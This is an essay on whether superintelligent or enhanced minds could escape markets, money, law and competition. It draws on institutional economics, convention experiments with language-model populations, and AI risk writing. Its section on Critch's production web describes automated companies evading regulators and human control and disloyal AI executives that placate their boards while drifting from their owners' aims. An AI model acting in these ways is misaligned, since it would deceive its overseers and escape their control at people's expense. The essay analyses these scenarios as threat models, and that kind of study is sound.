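# Whether superintelligent minds could escape social and economic institutions

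## What is an institution, and what would it mean to escape one?

An institution is a lasting set of rules, roles and expectations that shapes how agents deal with one another. Examples include property, money, law, markets, marriage and queuing. Social scientists have mostly studied institutions among humans, but some philosophers and futurists ask whether they would also bind minds far more capable than ours. They discuss both superintelligences and enhanced humans. A superintelligence is a mind, or a system acting as one, that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. An enhanced human is a person, or a software copy of a person's brain, whose abilities have risen well beyond the present human range.

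Some people hope that superintelligent minds would be free of markets, law, money and competition. Others reply that these systems arise and renew themselves wherever several agents interact, whatever the agents are like. It is hard to say who is right without first settling what an institution is and what would count as escaping one, and people who share the hope often mean quite different things by it.

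### Rules and equilibria

The economic historian Douglass North did most to spread the view that institutions are rules. *Institutions* (North, 1991) defines them as "humanly devised constraints" on political, economic and social life. Some are formal, such as constitutions and property rights, and others are informal, such as taboos and codes of conduct. People need them because cooperation is easy only in special conditions. Two traders who deal with each other often and know each other's record can usually rely on trust. When there are many traders who meet only once and know little about each other, they can gain by cheating, so somebody has to spend resources on defining and enforcing agreements. Economists use the term "transaction costs" for the costs of finding a partner, agreeing on terms and making sure the deal is kept. North and John Wallis estimated that these costs took up 25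 percent of American national product in 1870 and 45 percent in 1970. The economy put more of its effort into transactions as it became richer and technically more capable, which is at least a reason not to assume that capability makes institutions decline.

North's Nobel lecture, *Economic Performance through Time* (1993), also distinguished institutions, the rules of the game, from organisations, the players, such as firms, trade unions, churches, universities and political parties. A central bank, for example, is an organisation, while money is an institution. An agent can leave or destroy an organisation without ending the institution. When a bank fails, its creditors still count their losses in money and pursue them under bankruptcy law.

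A written rule does not constrain anyone by itself. *Institutions, rules, and equilibria* (Hindriks and Guala, 2014) gives the example of a French law of 1799 that forbade women to wear trousers and was still law in 2010, long after anyone had tried to apply it. Its other example is the American highway with an official limit of 65 miles per hour, on which many cars travel at between 65 and 75. The police gain little by chasing a driver at 67, so they concentrate on those above 75. Drivers know this and stay below 75. Each side's conduct makes sense given the other's, and the limit in practice is 75.

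Examples like this favour a second account, on which institutions are equilibria. An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour in which no agent can do better by changing only its own conduct. David Lewis used the idea in 1969 to explain conventions. Drivers do not much care whether they keep left or right, as long as everybody does the same. Both patterns are equilibria, and a population keeps to one of them because each driver expects the others to.

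To explain property, Hindriks and Guala imagine two people who each decide whether to use a piece of land or leave it alone. Their payoffs are as follows, with the first person's listed first.

| | Second person uses it | Second person leaves it |
|---|---|---|
| **First person uses it** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| **First person leaves it** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both use the land they fight, and both get nothing. If both leave it, either could do better by moving in. In the two stable outcomes, one uses the land and the other gives way, but the two people are exactly alike, so they have no basis for deciding who should yield. They could choose at random. If each uses the land half the time, using it brings an average of 1 (half of 2 plus half of 0), and leaving it also brings 1. If they instead adopt the rule that whoever arrived first uses the land, and each is equally likely to be first, each averages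 1.5. Neither gains by breaking the rule, since a latecomer who moves in gets 0 instead of 1, and no step of this calculation depends on how clever they are.

Speckled wood butterflies behave very similarly. Males compete for patches of sunlight on the forest floor, and the male already in place nearly always keeps his patch. Hindriks and Guala do not call this an institution, because the butterflies can follow only that one pattern, whereas people express their rules in symbols and can invent new ones. Their own definition, that institutions are rules in equilibrium, joins the two accounts. If they are right, a more intelligent agent should be better at devising institutions and switching between them, but this does not mean it could do without them.

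Money works the same way. In medieval Finland squirrel pelts were money, and a trader who had no use for fur could still accept a pelt because he expected the next trader to accept it too. Some philosophers and economists object to combining rules and equilibria in one account. Hodgson (2015), in *On defining institutions*, argues that defining a class of things is a different job from analysing how its members work. Searle, in *Status functions and institutional facts*, holds that only constitutive rules, which make an activity possible as the rules of chess do, can explain institutions at all. For the question of escape, it matters more whether an institution is a constraint or an equilibrium. A strong or clever enough agent might escape a constraint alone, but an agent who leaves an equilibrium alone usually does worse, like a trader who refuses pelts and then has no money to buy salt.

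### Where the hope comes from

Much of the hope of escape comes from transhumanism, the movement to use technology to take people beyond the limits they were born with. According to *Marxist Transhumanism?* (Noonan, 2021), the biologist Julian Huxley coined the word in 1957, thinking of what knowledge of the genome would let people do to their own species. The ambition is older than the word, as Condorcet, writing during the French Revolution, already saw no assignable limit to the length of a human life.

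These are limits of the body, and many transhumanists have been content to leave social arrangements roughly as they are. Ray Kurzweil, who forecasts runaway growth of machine intelligence called the Singularity, wants open free markets to guide it. James Hughes looks to public institutions to give everyone fair access to enhancement. Writers who hope to escape institutions add them to the list of inherited limits.

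Gillis (2020), in *Anarchy and Transhumanism*, argues that expanding physical freedom will help to expand social freedom, and anarchist transhumanists want both. New technology tends to favour attackers, because a defender has to guard every way in and an attacker needs only one. Large, rigid institutions therefore become harder to defend as people's powers grow. Gillis expects individuals to become so powerful that they have to settle disagreements by consensus, as though each had a veto, and majorities can no longer coerce minorities. This conclusion seems too quick, because if anybody can block anything, deadlock or violence is as likely as consensus unless people already share some expectations about when a veto is fair.

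Steinhoff (2021), in *The Oppression of Nature and the Latent Transhumanism of Marxism*, argues that Marxism is transhumanist at heart because it should see nature, like religion and capital, as a barrier to what people can make of themselves. Trotsky expected communist humanity to bring breathing, digestion and reproduction under the control of reason, and to turn itself into a "higher social biologic type". But improving people would not be enough by itself, because on Steinhoff's reading of Marx, capital is a system that reproduces itself through competition and would drive capitalists to seek profit even if none of them were greedy. Scott Alexander's 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch* similarly describes competition as a trap, and presents a superintelligence as a possible way out.

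Noonan thinks that the Marxist and transhumanist projects cannot be joined. Socialism proposes a way to share relatively scarce goods among creatures who need them and who need one another. In the thoroughgoing form that Noonan considers the only real one, transhumanism aims to abolish those needs. If it succeeded, every social and political institution would become irrelevant, including socialist ones. The limiting case is a superintelligence that can think whatever it wants into existence, and for which, Noonan writes, "there is no outside".

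Noonan does not want this future, but the description gives the hope of escape in its purest form. It assumes that nothing is scarce and that there is nobody else. The second assumption is easy to miss because Noonan makes it by imagining a single superintelligence. If there were two such minds, each would have the other outside it, and they would need some way to settle whose wishes would determine what happened to a given piece of matter.

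### Three senses of escape

Steinhoff, Noonan and Gillis are in fact describing different things. It helps to have names for them: exit, solitude and immunity.

Exit means leaving a particular institution, such as capitalism or human law. This happens often, and it usually leads to another institution. Finland, for example, stopped using squirrel pelts as currency but kept using money. Even revolutions change less than their makers intend. North (1990), in *Institutions, Institutional Change and Economic Performance*, observes that American society after independence remained much as it had been in colonial times, because informal constraints outlast formal ones. North also discusses the Nuer, a cattle-keeping people studied by the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard. They had no state, courts or police, but they still lived within a set of institutions. They rarely raided cattle within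 the tribe, because a raid could start a feud that would hurt the raider's whole family, so relatives held would-be raiders back.

An agent who is alone has no institutions because there is no one else to deal with. Demsetz (1967), in *Toward a Theory of Property Rights*, remarks that property rights play no role in the world of Robinson Crusoe, since their purpose is to help people form reasonable expectations about one another. Alone on the island, Crusoe has no property or debts, but he still faces scarcity because he can run out of food.

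Immunity means living among other agents without being subject to any institution. This is the boldest sense of escape, and probably what most people picture when they imagine a superintelligence that stands above money and law. Great power over others does not obviously bring immunity. North gives the extreme example of the slave owner, who had almost every legal advantage and still had to spend resources on watching and measuring the slaves' work. Perfect supervision cost more than it brought in, so owners gave slaves some rights over their own labour, and in classical times slaves frequently bought their freedom. A superintelligence might not have to bargain in this way, because it might find supervision easy or have no use for anyone's labour.

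A claim can hold in one of these senses and fail in another. For example, the claim that a superintelligence would have no use for money is true almost by definition if it is alone. It is also plausible as a claim about exit, since two superintelligences might well drop the dollar and keep a ledger of computing time owed. But that ledger becomes money once third parties accept its entries as payment. To establish immunity, one would have to show that these agents had nothing to exchange or no need to keep track of it. Gillis's future raises the same difficulty because it offers exit from the state and majority rule, but its practice of consensus with vetoes is clearly a rule in equilibrium. Gillis could fairly answer that anarchists object to domination and not to every shared rule, but that would mean they were never seeking immunity.

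### Sorting the constraints

Whether greater intelligence would weaken an institution's constraints depends on their source. There are four possible sources, and an institution may rely on several at once. We can test whether a constraint depends on a particular source by imagining that source gone, keeping the others fixed, and seeing whether the constraint survives.

North thinks many institutional constraints exist because minds are limited. When people have "limited information and limited computational ability", he argues in his 1990 book, constraints make it easier for them to deal with one another. Hindriks and Guala likewise credit institutions with saving cognitive effort. More intelligence would directly weaken this reason for constraints. But even North's own theory includes another reason, because it drops the assumption that people are fully rational but keeps scarcity, and with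 it competition.

Some institutions exist because several agents have different aims, as in the property game. Separate agents can also need an institution when their aims agree. Drivers who all want only to avoid a crash still have to pick a side of the road. In discussing firms, North similarly argues that transacting would take substantial resources even if everyone had the same objective.

An institution may exist because resources and physics are limited, and Demsetz describes a case that comes close to isolating this source. Before the fur trade, the Montagnais around Quebec hunted freely and had no private rights in land. The trade made furs valuable, so each hunter's catch became a significant loss to the others. By the early eighteenth century, families in the region were marking out hunting territories. No such rights appeared on the southwestern plains, where the animals wandered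 widely and had little commercial value. The hunters' intelligence had not changed. The change was mainly in the value of the animals, but contact with European traders must have altered a good deal else, so the case is only suggestive.

Institutions may constrain minds because society forms those minds in the first place. People get their language, and many of the categories they think in, from a culture that existed before them. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, argues that even an intelligence described in the singular has "collective preconditions" in what others pass on to it and in the institutions and incentives around it. This sort of constraint could persist even when an agent is alone, as when Robinson Crusoe kept a calendar on his island.

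If every car on a highway had a superintelligent driver, the speed limit would no longer need to allow for slow reactions and misjudged distances. Physical limits would remain, since braking distance grows roughly with the square of speed, but these are a constraint rather than an institution, because even a lone driver on an empty road would slow down for a bend. Drivers would also still need to know what the others will do, and each might prefer that someone else give way, so some shared rule about speed and precedence would survive, though it might change from second to second. Upbringing explains very little about the limit beyond the round number and the use of miles. People drive at 75 when the limit is 65 largely because catching every small offence is more trouble to the police than it is worth. If the police also had better minds and could detect offences with almost no effort, they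 could hold drivers to 65 for the first time.

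## How do institutions keep going without anyone in charge?

Nobody chose 75 miles an hour as the working speed limit on American highways, but each day of traffic gives drivers and police a new reason to keep to it. Many writers think that money, language and much of customary law began in a similar way. The idea that institutions can arise without a designer and renew themselves is well supported, but it isn't enough to show that they will last whatever their members are like. People who doubt that superintelligent minds could escape institutions often draw that conclusion, reasoning that such institutions have nobody to overrule and nothing to switch off.

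### Money without a founder

In 1892 the Austrian economist Carl Menger, in *On the Origins of Money*, asked why people trade useful goods for metal disks they cannot use. The traditional answer, since Plato and Aristotle, was that a law or a general agreement had turned the disks into money. Menger objected that people would have remembered such a momentous decision, repeated in many places, and that no trustworthy record of one exists.

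His own explanation begins with barter. Suppose A wants something B has, B wants something C has, and C wants something A has. All three could gain, but no two of them can make a deal, so usually no trade happens. Goods differ, however, in "saleableness", by which he meant how easily an owner can sell at any convenient time without taking a poor price, and this makes indirect trade possible. Corn sells on an organised market for very nearly the current price, while the owner of astronomical instruments or Sanskrit writings may have to wait a long time or accept a heavy loss. Someone who has instruments and needs shoes therefore does well to accept corn, even if they already have plenty, because corn will be easier to exchange for shoes.

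Taking corn in order to pass it on benefits even the first trader who tries it. Menger expected the "most discerning and capable" people to see the advantage first, and others to copy them after noticing how well they did. As more traders do this, corn becomes easier to sell, and the next trader has a stronger reason to take it. Eventually one or two goods become so much easier to sell than the rest that people accept them out of habit. These were usually precious metals, which are scarce, durable, divisible and cheap to carry. Governments came later, to certify the coins and set standards.

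Menger's account of how money grew out of barter is a reconstruction. He found no record of decrees founding money, but the barter stage is no better documented. Other scholars trace money to debts and taxes, which would give rulers a much larger role. Even if coinage began in some other way, Menger's argument explains how an institution can arise from choices people made for other reasons. It also weakens the hope that superintelligent minds could escape institutions, because the cleverest traders start the process. A population of only such traders would presumably arrive at money sooner.

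Friedrich Hayek is better known for arguing that prices gather knowledge no central planner could hold, but he also wrote more generally about "spontaneous order", which results from people's actions without any of them having designed it. *The Road to Servomechanisms* (Oliva 2015) traces how he drew on cybernetics, the postwar study of control and communication in animals and machines. One of its main concepts is feedback, in which the output of one part of a system eventually affects that part's input. Negative feedback corrects departures from a state, as when an overheated animal sweats until it cools, while positive feedback magnifies them. In Menger's account of money, positive feedback helps a good become money, as each new user draws in others. Once the good is established, negative feedback keeps it in use, because a trader who refuses it does badly and soon comes back to it.

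The trader comes back, and Lewis's drivers keep to one side of the road, because everybody expects everybody else to do the same. Lewis also required these expectations to be common knowledge, so that everyone knows of them, knows that the others know of them, and so on. People don't need to have agreed to anything. What they did last week leads them to expect the same this week, and acting on that expectation sets a precedent for next week.

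If precedent determines which rules a group follows, similar groups should end up with different rules, and they often do. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) cites survey data on sharecropping, in which a landowner and a labourer divide the harvest. In more than 300 Indian villages, almost everyone within a village used the same terms, but the terms differed even between villages with similar soil, rainfall and landholdings.

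### How the pattern outlives its makers

Lewis's account works even if everyone remembers how the convention began. The sociologists Peter Berger and Thomas Luckmann, in *The Social Construction of Reality* (1966), focused more on what happens when newcomers arrive. Two people who live together fall into routines, since habits save them from deciding everything each time. The habits become roles as each comes to see the other as the one who cooks or the one who fetches water. The pair could still easily drop the arrangement, but their children cannot, because they meet it as a fact about the world and learn it along with their language. The children also ask why, so the adults give justifications and introduce penalties for anyone who isn't persuaded. When the children grow up and behave as they have learned to, they keep the arrangement going.

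A superintelligence might have no childhood of this kind, and it might see at once that a rule began as somebody's habit. That would weaken this hold a good deal. It would weaken the hold that Lewis described much less, since people who understand that banknotes are a convention still accept them.

The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann went further and left people out of social systems. He borrowed the term "autopoiesis", or self-production, from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who coined it to describe how a living cell makes its own components. For Luhmann, a social system consists of communications, each of which follows from earlier ones and makes later ones possible. In the economy, these communications are payments. I can pay you only because somebody paid me, and my payment lets you pay somebody else. In law, a judgment counts as law because of earlier statutes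 and judgments, and later courts rely on it. Human minds are part of the system's environment, and the system needs them much as a cell needs nutrients.

On Luhmann's view, superintelligences could replace every banker and customer without changing anything essential about the economy, as long as payments still led to payments. Few theories make institutions so independent of what their members are like. But Luhmann explains what it is for an economy to continue and says little about when one will stop. If agents no longer had any use for being paid, the chain of payments would break and, by his definition, the economy would have ended. To know whether that will happen, we have to look at the agents' reasons.

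Greif and Laitin (2004), in *A Theory of Endogenous Institutional Change*, argue that an institution can change from within by slowly altering the conditions that sustain it. They treat an institution as an equilibrium, in which each person's conduct is already the best response to everyone else's, so it seems that change can only come from outside. Some of the conditions that sustain the equilibrium, such as the climate, may indeed be independent of the institution. But the institution gradually alters others, which they call quasi-parameters and which people can treat as fixed from day to day. An institution reinforces itself when these changes widen the range of situations in which people do best by complying, and undermines itself when they narrow that range. Behaviour may look the same for decades during this process and change only when the narrowing reaches a critical level.

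State pensions are one example. People with a secure income in old age live longer, and people who can count on a pension have fewer children. This leaves fewer workers for each pensioner, so the expected return from the scheme falls. But a larger share of the population is now old, so political support for the scheme grows and it becomes harder to abolish.

### Being stuck with the worse convention

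Suppose the members of a large population meet in random pairs, and each has to use convention A or convention B. The payoffs are as follows, with the first agent's listed first.

| | Second agent uses A | Second agent uses B |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent uses A** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **First agent uses B** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Let *p* be the share of partners who use A. Using A brings 2*p* on average, and using B brings 1 − *p*, so A is better when *p* is greater than one third. If 20 percent of partners use A, it brings 0.4 against 0.8 for B, and anyone who has tried A has reason to go back to B. If 40 percent use A, it brings 0.8 against 0.6, and everyone has reason to use it. A population that already uses A is harder to shift than one that uses B, since B is better only once more than two thirds of partners use it.

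When everyone uses B, an agent who switches alone gets 0 instead of 1. Intelligence doesn't change this payoff, so even a brilliant agent stays with B. It can see that everyone would be twice as well off under A, but it can't bring that about by switching alone. It might be able to change what others do. If *p* is the share of partners using A, an early switcher loses 1 − 3*p* per meeting, which falls from 1 at the start to 0 when *p* reaches one third. A rich agent could cover these losses until the share passed one third, and then stop paying. This would be exit from B, but only by moving the population to A.

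Now suppose that all the agents are brilliant and can communicate. One of them proposes that everybody use A from noon tomorrow. The others can believe a partner who agrees, because an agent who secretly planned to keep using B would only hurt itself by persuading its partner to use A. Each expects the rest to switch, so each switches. Superintelligent agents might do this in a fraction of a second, but people can also do it with enough organisation, as Sweden did when it moved its traffic from the left side of the road to the right on a single morning in September 1967.

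To switch from B to A, the minds would still need a common language and a channel that each knew the others were using. After the switch, they would keep to A for the same reason they had kept to B. This case is also easy because they all preferred A. If half of them did better under A and half under B, they would have to bargain, and they could not work out who should give way just by being clever.

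### An experiment with language models

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, looked for conventions among large language models, which are programs that learn to predict text by training on huge amounts of it. They used the naming game, a standard model of how a group comes to share a word. In the main runs, the population was 24 copies of one model. In each round, two copies picked at random each chose a letter from a list of ten. If the letters matched, both gained 100 points, and if not, both lost 50. Each copy saw a record of only its own last five meetings. The instructions did not mention a population, and nothing rewarded agreement across the whole group.

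With all four models tested, the whole population came to use one letter. This happened within about 15 rounds for three of the models and took longer for Llama 2, the least advanced. Populations of 200 agents also agreed on one letter, at a similar speed.

Something besides chance influenced the choice of letter. When the researchers cut the list to Q and M, single agents with an empty memory picked the two about equally often. Yet populations of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 settled on M in all 40 runs, and populations of Llama 2 did so in 36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet settled on M in 26 of 40, which could be chance. For Llama 3.1, the researchers traced the bias to how agents reacted to their first few meetings. An agent that had played M and then Q, and failed both times, chose M next in 85 percent of cases. An agent that had played Q and then M, and failed both times, chose Q next in only 45 percent.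 Over many meetings, this difference led the whole group to settle on M.

Flint Ashery and colleagues then started populations in full agreement on one letter and added a committed minority of agents that always used the other. The number of committed agents needed to overturn the convention varied enormously.

| Model (population) | To overturn M | To overturn Q |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (48) | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
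| Llama 3.1 (24) | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (24) | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 (24) | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The zero means that Llama 3.1 populations abandoned Q without any pressure at all. In similar experiments with people, about 25 percent was enough.

Both letters earned the same reward, so an agent that knew the true shares would switch only when more than half of its partners had. Most of the numbers in the table are below half, probably because the agents judged from a handful of meetings and readily copied their partners, so a few stubborn partners could set off a run of changes. More capable agents might make a convention more stable, because they would not mistake a short run of failures for a change in the population. But they might also make it less stable, by seeing a change coming and switching early.

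Group size also affects whether a population agrees and what it agrees on. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, extracted each model's choice probabilities and used them to simulate much larger groups. Above a certain size, every population that reached agreement settled on the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the pair of words. The winning word was hard to predict from the preferences of individual agents. Given "her" and "his", two models converged on "her" and two on "his", although single agents of all four had nearly the same preferences. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) mentions work by De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia in which language models agreed on arbitrary choices only in groups below a critical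 size, which differed from model to model.

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) doubt that the conventions emerged spontaneously. They showed the rules of the game to 14 models, and most identified it as a coordination game in which it is best to repeat a choice that has worked. The agents may therefore have been reproducing research from their training data. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) respond that the models answered as if they faced a single partner. If each agent had simply stuck to its first successful choice, they argue, different pairs would have kept different letters, the population would never have agreed, and a minority could not have overturned an established convention.

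The reply seems right, since knowing that groups tend to converge does not tell an agent which letter to pick. But the agents' readiness to adapt may still come from human text, which would make them a poor guide to very different minds. Anagnou and Salge add that the experimenters supplied the motive by awarding points for a match. The experiment is therefore good evidence that agents who want to coordinate can build a convention that nobody designed, but it does not show whether superintelligent agents would have anything to coordinate about.

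### From self-reproducing to inescapable

People can deliberately reform institutions that nobody designed, and such institutions have often ended. Precious metals, which Menger thought far more saleable than anything else, no longer circulate as everyday money anywhere, largely because of laws that governments passed.

An institution can also cause its own failure. Avner Greif's *Building a State* traces the rise and decline of medieval Genoa, where powerful clans competed for control. From the 1190s the Genoese hired an outsider, the podestà, to govern for a limited term with his own soldiers, and a clan that attacked another could expect him to fight against it. This kept the peace for several generations, but it relied on balancing the clans against one another. Each clan therefore still had reason to build up its strength, and the system broke down in the fourteenth century. In Greif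 and Laitin's terms, the clans' strength was a quasi-parameter, and the podestà's rule undermined itself even though everyone was responding sensibly to everyone else.

A self-reproducing institution continues while certain conditions hold, but those conditions can change, sometimes because of the institution itself. Self-reproduction therefore doesn't show that any particular institution is inescapable. The argument is stronger for institutions in general. Genoa went on to have a doge rather than no government, and the countries that gave up the gold standard kept money. But to show that agents will always rebuild institutions of some kind, one has to identify a lasting reason for them to do so, such as competition or the need to coordinate, and self-reproduction doesn't provide one.

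Greater intelligence would help with much of this. Cleverer Genoese might have noticed that their peace gave the clans reason to arm, and changed the terms before the critical point. Cleverer agents would also spend less time stuck in conventions like B, because they could quickly find and agree on a better one. But foresight is just as useful to those who profit from an existing arrangement, since they could see threats to it early and strengthen it.

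Agents would still need shared expectations. Even if they could replace any convention within a second, they would have to know which one is in force at a given moment. That requires an understanding of whose proposals count, how many agents must confirm them and when a change takes effect. This understanding works only if each agent expects the others to respect it. They could revise it too, but they would have to agree on how.

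## Does competition bind agents however intelligent they are?

Unlike self-reproduction, competition could be a lasting reason why superintelligent minds can't escape institutions. When several agents want the same limited resources, those who give something up to get ahead grow at the expense of those who keep it, and the rest then have to give it up too. This can happen even if no one is stupid or greedy, so it seems to apply to superintelligences as much as to humans. But competition constrains agents in several ways. Greater intelligence helps them escape some of these constraints but not others, for which competitors need an agreement.

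### Traps that everyone can see

Scott Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* is the classic statement of the argument. Moloch is an ancient god of child sacrifice, and Alexander uses the name for whatever keeps a system going even when everyone in it hates it.

In one of Alexander's examples, a thousand fish farms share a lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm's waste costs every farm, including itself, $1 a month, so if they all pollute, nobody earns anything. A filter that stops a farm's waste costs $300 a month. If every farm runs one, each earns $700. But if one owner then switches off the filter, that farm earns $999 and the others drop to $699. Every owner has this incentive, whatever the others do, because a filter costs its owner $300 and saves that owner $1.

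Very intelligent agents stuck with the worse of two conventions can escape it by announcing a time to switch, since none of them gains by lying about it. The fish farmers could make a similar announcement, but each would then do best by going back on it, even if they all understood the problem perfectly.

Another of Alexander's examples works through survival rather than decisions. Rats settle on an island with plenty of food and spend their spare time on art. They breed until food runs short. One sect then gives up art to spend more time foraging, and slightly fewer of its members die in each generation. Eventually there are no artists left, even if none of the other rats ever chose to give up art.

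Alexander thinks four things have kept competitive traps from ruining us: spare resources, physical limits, the need to please customers and voters, and coordination. Technology threatens the first three. A coffee plantation, for example, has to treat its workers well enough to attract them, but only until a machine can pick coffee more cheaply. On this view, a more capable population is under more pressure to compete.

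Critics of the essay reply that people escape many of these traps because they meet the same people again, care about one another a little, and belong to families and firms with their own rules. Some think even a small departure from complete selfishness would be enough.

Suppose each farm owner on the lake cares as much about a dollar lost by another farm as about five cents of their own. The filter is then worth $1 to its owner plus 999 times five cents, or about $51, which is far less than the $300 it costs. Kindness alone would keep the filters on only if the owners valued a neighbour's dollar at about 30 cents. Rules work better, because if each farm pays $1 a month for an inspector who reliably catches polluters and fines them $400, every owner has reason to run the filter, and each earns $699. Smarter owners might reach this agreement sooner and police it more cheaply, but they would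 still need an institution like this to escape the race to pollute.

*Moloch Hasn't Won*, an essay replying to Alexander, objects that people who despair about competition usually imagine something close to perfect competition, in which anyone who won't sacrifice something for an advantage loses to someone who will. Real competitors often have some slack. For example, a firm with loyal customers can overpay its staff for years. This is a good reason not to despair about the present economy, but it may not apply to superintelligences, because faster and better-informed rivals would probably find and exploit one another's slack much sooner.

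### The production web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Andrew Critch, 2021) describes processes that continue despite interference and don't depend on which agents carry out which steps. A group walking to a restaurant is a simple example. If one walker gets distracted, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Whoever is in front chooses the way. Someone who wants to keep one member away from the restaurant may find it easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere.

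Critch's main example is a story about an economy he calls the production web. Software companies start selling an assistant that can do most of a manager's job. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so nearly all companies adopt it. The most automated companies in construction, materials and utilities begin to trade mainly with one another, and within a few years they have replaced almost all their human workers. Human banks are too slow for them, so they switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators with no paper trail to audit. Legal cases against the companies are hard to bring because they sell people many goods at very low prices. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' aims conflict with human survival, people depend on them too much to stop them. Eventually the companies use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that humans need and machines don't.

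In Critch's second version, the software replaces engineers before managers. In a third, the banks automate themselves and keep the companies' business. Regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies, and the stricter countries either relax their rules or decline. All the versions end the same way because competitive pressure works as a negative feedback loop. Any company that goes back to slower human managers loses business to the others, and the economy as a whole continues to automate. Critch therefore thinks we probably need two kinds of remedy, one to make sure that each agent strongly prefers not to push humanity aside and one to reduce the competitive pressure itself.

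The fastest version takes about two years and involves companies that consist entirely of software. Three of them begin to cover the planet with factories that build more factories. To avoid conflict, they agree to divide the Earth and the space above it into three sectors, and each fortifies its own. By then they have completely escaped human law, but they have also set up boundaries that each respects as long as the others do, and these seem to be a form of property.

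In the comments on Critch's post, Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI systems do what their owners want, asked why the companies in the story would turn against their own shareholders. An automated company has to produce efficiently to survive, but it could still spend the money it earns on what its owners want. If food and oxygen were running out, a company loyal to its owners would work as hard to secure those as it does to secure electricity.

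Critch replied that the loyalty would wear away through bargaining failures. In his scenario, each board of directors at first checks regularly on its automated chief executive, but the checks slow the company down, so the board asks for fewer. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they never agree to stop. Christiano answered that a system is disloyal if it keeps its board happy while moving further from what the board really wants. Carl Shulman, another researcher, added that a handful of powerful governments could force a slowdown, and would have a strong motive to do so if their own AI advisers honestly warned them that they were about to die.

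Christiano seems to be right that competition alone is not enough to produce this ending. That ending would also require machines that fail their owners, or owners and governments that fail to act on a clear warning. But competition could still lead people to rely on such machines too early, and Shulman himself called it the main reason anyone would give inadequate systems so much freedom. The machines' intelligence matters much less here than whom they serve and whether the people in charge can agree to wait.

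### Minds that can be copied and improved

In the production web, machines mostly replace people. The economist Robin Hanson has described an economy in which the competitors are a kind of enhanced human. They are emulations, software copies of human brains that can do paid work.

Suppose that running one copy of a mind costs $1 an hour and that an hour of its work sells for $5. Anyone who makes another copy gains $4 an hour, so people keep making them. As the number of copies grows, the price of their work falls, and copying stops being worthwhile only when the price is close to $1. This would happen even if every copy were a genius. If most of them refused to be copied, that would do little to keep the price up, since copies of a few willing workers could supply the whole market.

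An emulation could do better by owning something that others need and cannot easily copy, such as energy or land. The emulations could also agree to limit copying, but then any employer who secretly made another copy would gain, like the fish farmer who switches off the filter. Alexander fears that competition would also lead copies able to edit their own minds to remove everything that didn't help them work, including any love of art.

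People who upgrade their own bodies and brains might face similar pressure. Anders Sandberg, a transhumanist philosopher, defends morphological freedom, the right to change oneself, and expects people to use it to become more individual. *Transcendent Conformity*, a chapter on human agency and technology, calls this naive because it ignores the society in which people would make these choices. The chapter argues that if employers and rivals reward certain abilities, people who decline to enhance themselves may be unable to earn a living, so everyone with access to the technology has to keep up.

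How far this is true depends on what the enhancement is for. If twenty people apply for one job and all buy better memories, nineteen still won't get it. Each had to buy the upgrade only because the others did. But a treatment that prevents dementia is worth having even if everyone has it. Competition therefore enforces conformity most strongly where people want to be ahead of others. Greater ability gives no protection, because rivals have it too, so someone who has had ten upgrades is under the same pressure to buy the eleventh.

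In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues ask what happens to institutions if this kind of competition gradually replaces people. They argue that states, economies and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed humans to take part. A government that depends on taxes from wages, and on soldiers who might refuse to fight, has practical reasons to keep its citizens reasonably content. If AI systems earn most of the revenue and do most of the fighting, those reasons weaken, even though parliament and elections may remain. People would also lose the power to strike or take their business elsewhere.

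All of this could happen without any institution collapsing. Markets and governments could become more efficient than ever while people play a smaller and smaller part in them. Many of those who hope to escape institutions would hardly count this as success, because people would have lost their influence over these institutions but would still have to live with their effects.

### How small differences add up

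Even a minor sacrifice for art or kindness eventually matters a great deal to a powerful agent if it slows the agent's growth in every period.

Suppose two groups start at the same size. One puts everything into growth and grows at 10 percent per period. The other spends a little on things it enjoys and grows at 9.5 percent. The ratio of the first group's size to the second's grows by a factor of 1.10/1.095, or about 1.0046, each period, so after *t* periods the first group is about 1.0046 to the power *t* times as large.

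| Periods | Size of faster group relative to slower | Slower group's share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 1.6 | 39% |
| 500 | 10 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 95 | 1% |

The slower group does nothing wrong by its own standards, and no one attacks it. It grows enormously but still ends up with about a hundredth of everything. This is a simple case of selection, and the calculation doesn't depend on how intelligent either group is.

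The result depends on three assumptions. The first is that growth can go on indefinitely. After 1,000 periods at 9.5 percent, even the slower group is more than 10³⁹ times its original size. If it began with a tonne of machinery and grew by adding more, the machinery would by then weigh about as much as the Milky Way. Wealth can grow without getting heavier, but anything that needs matter or energy has to stop growing well before selection is complete.

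The second assumption is that the groups never agree to stop racing or to share what they gain. The third is that their conduct keeps differing in the same way. A group that started out 1 percent smaller but grew equally fast would always be 1 percent smaller. A group falls far behind only if its conduct keeps making it grow more slowly than the others.

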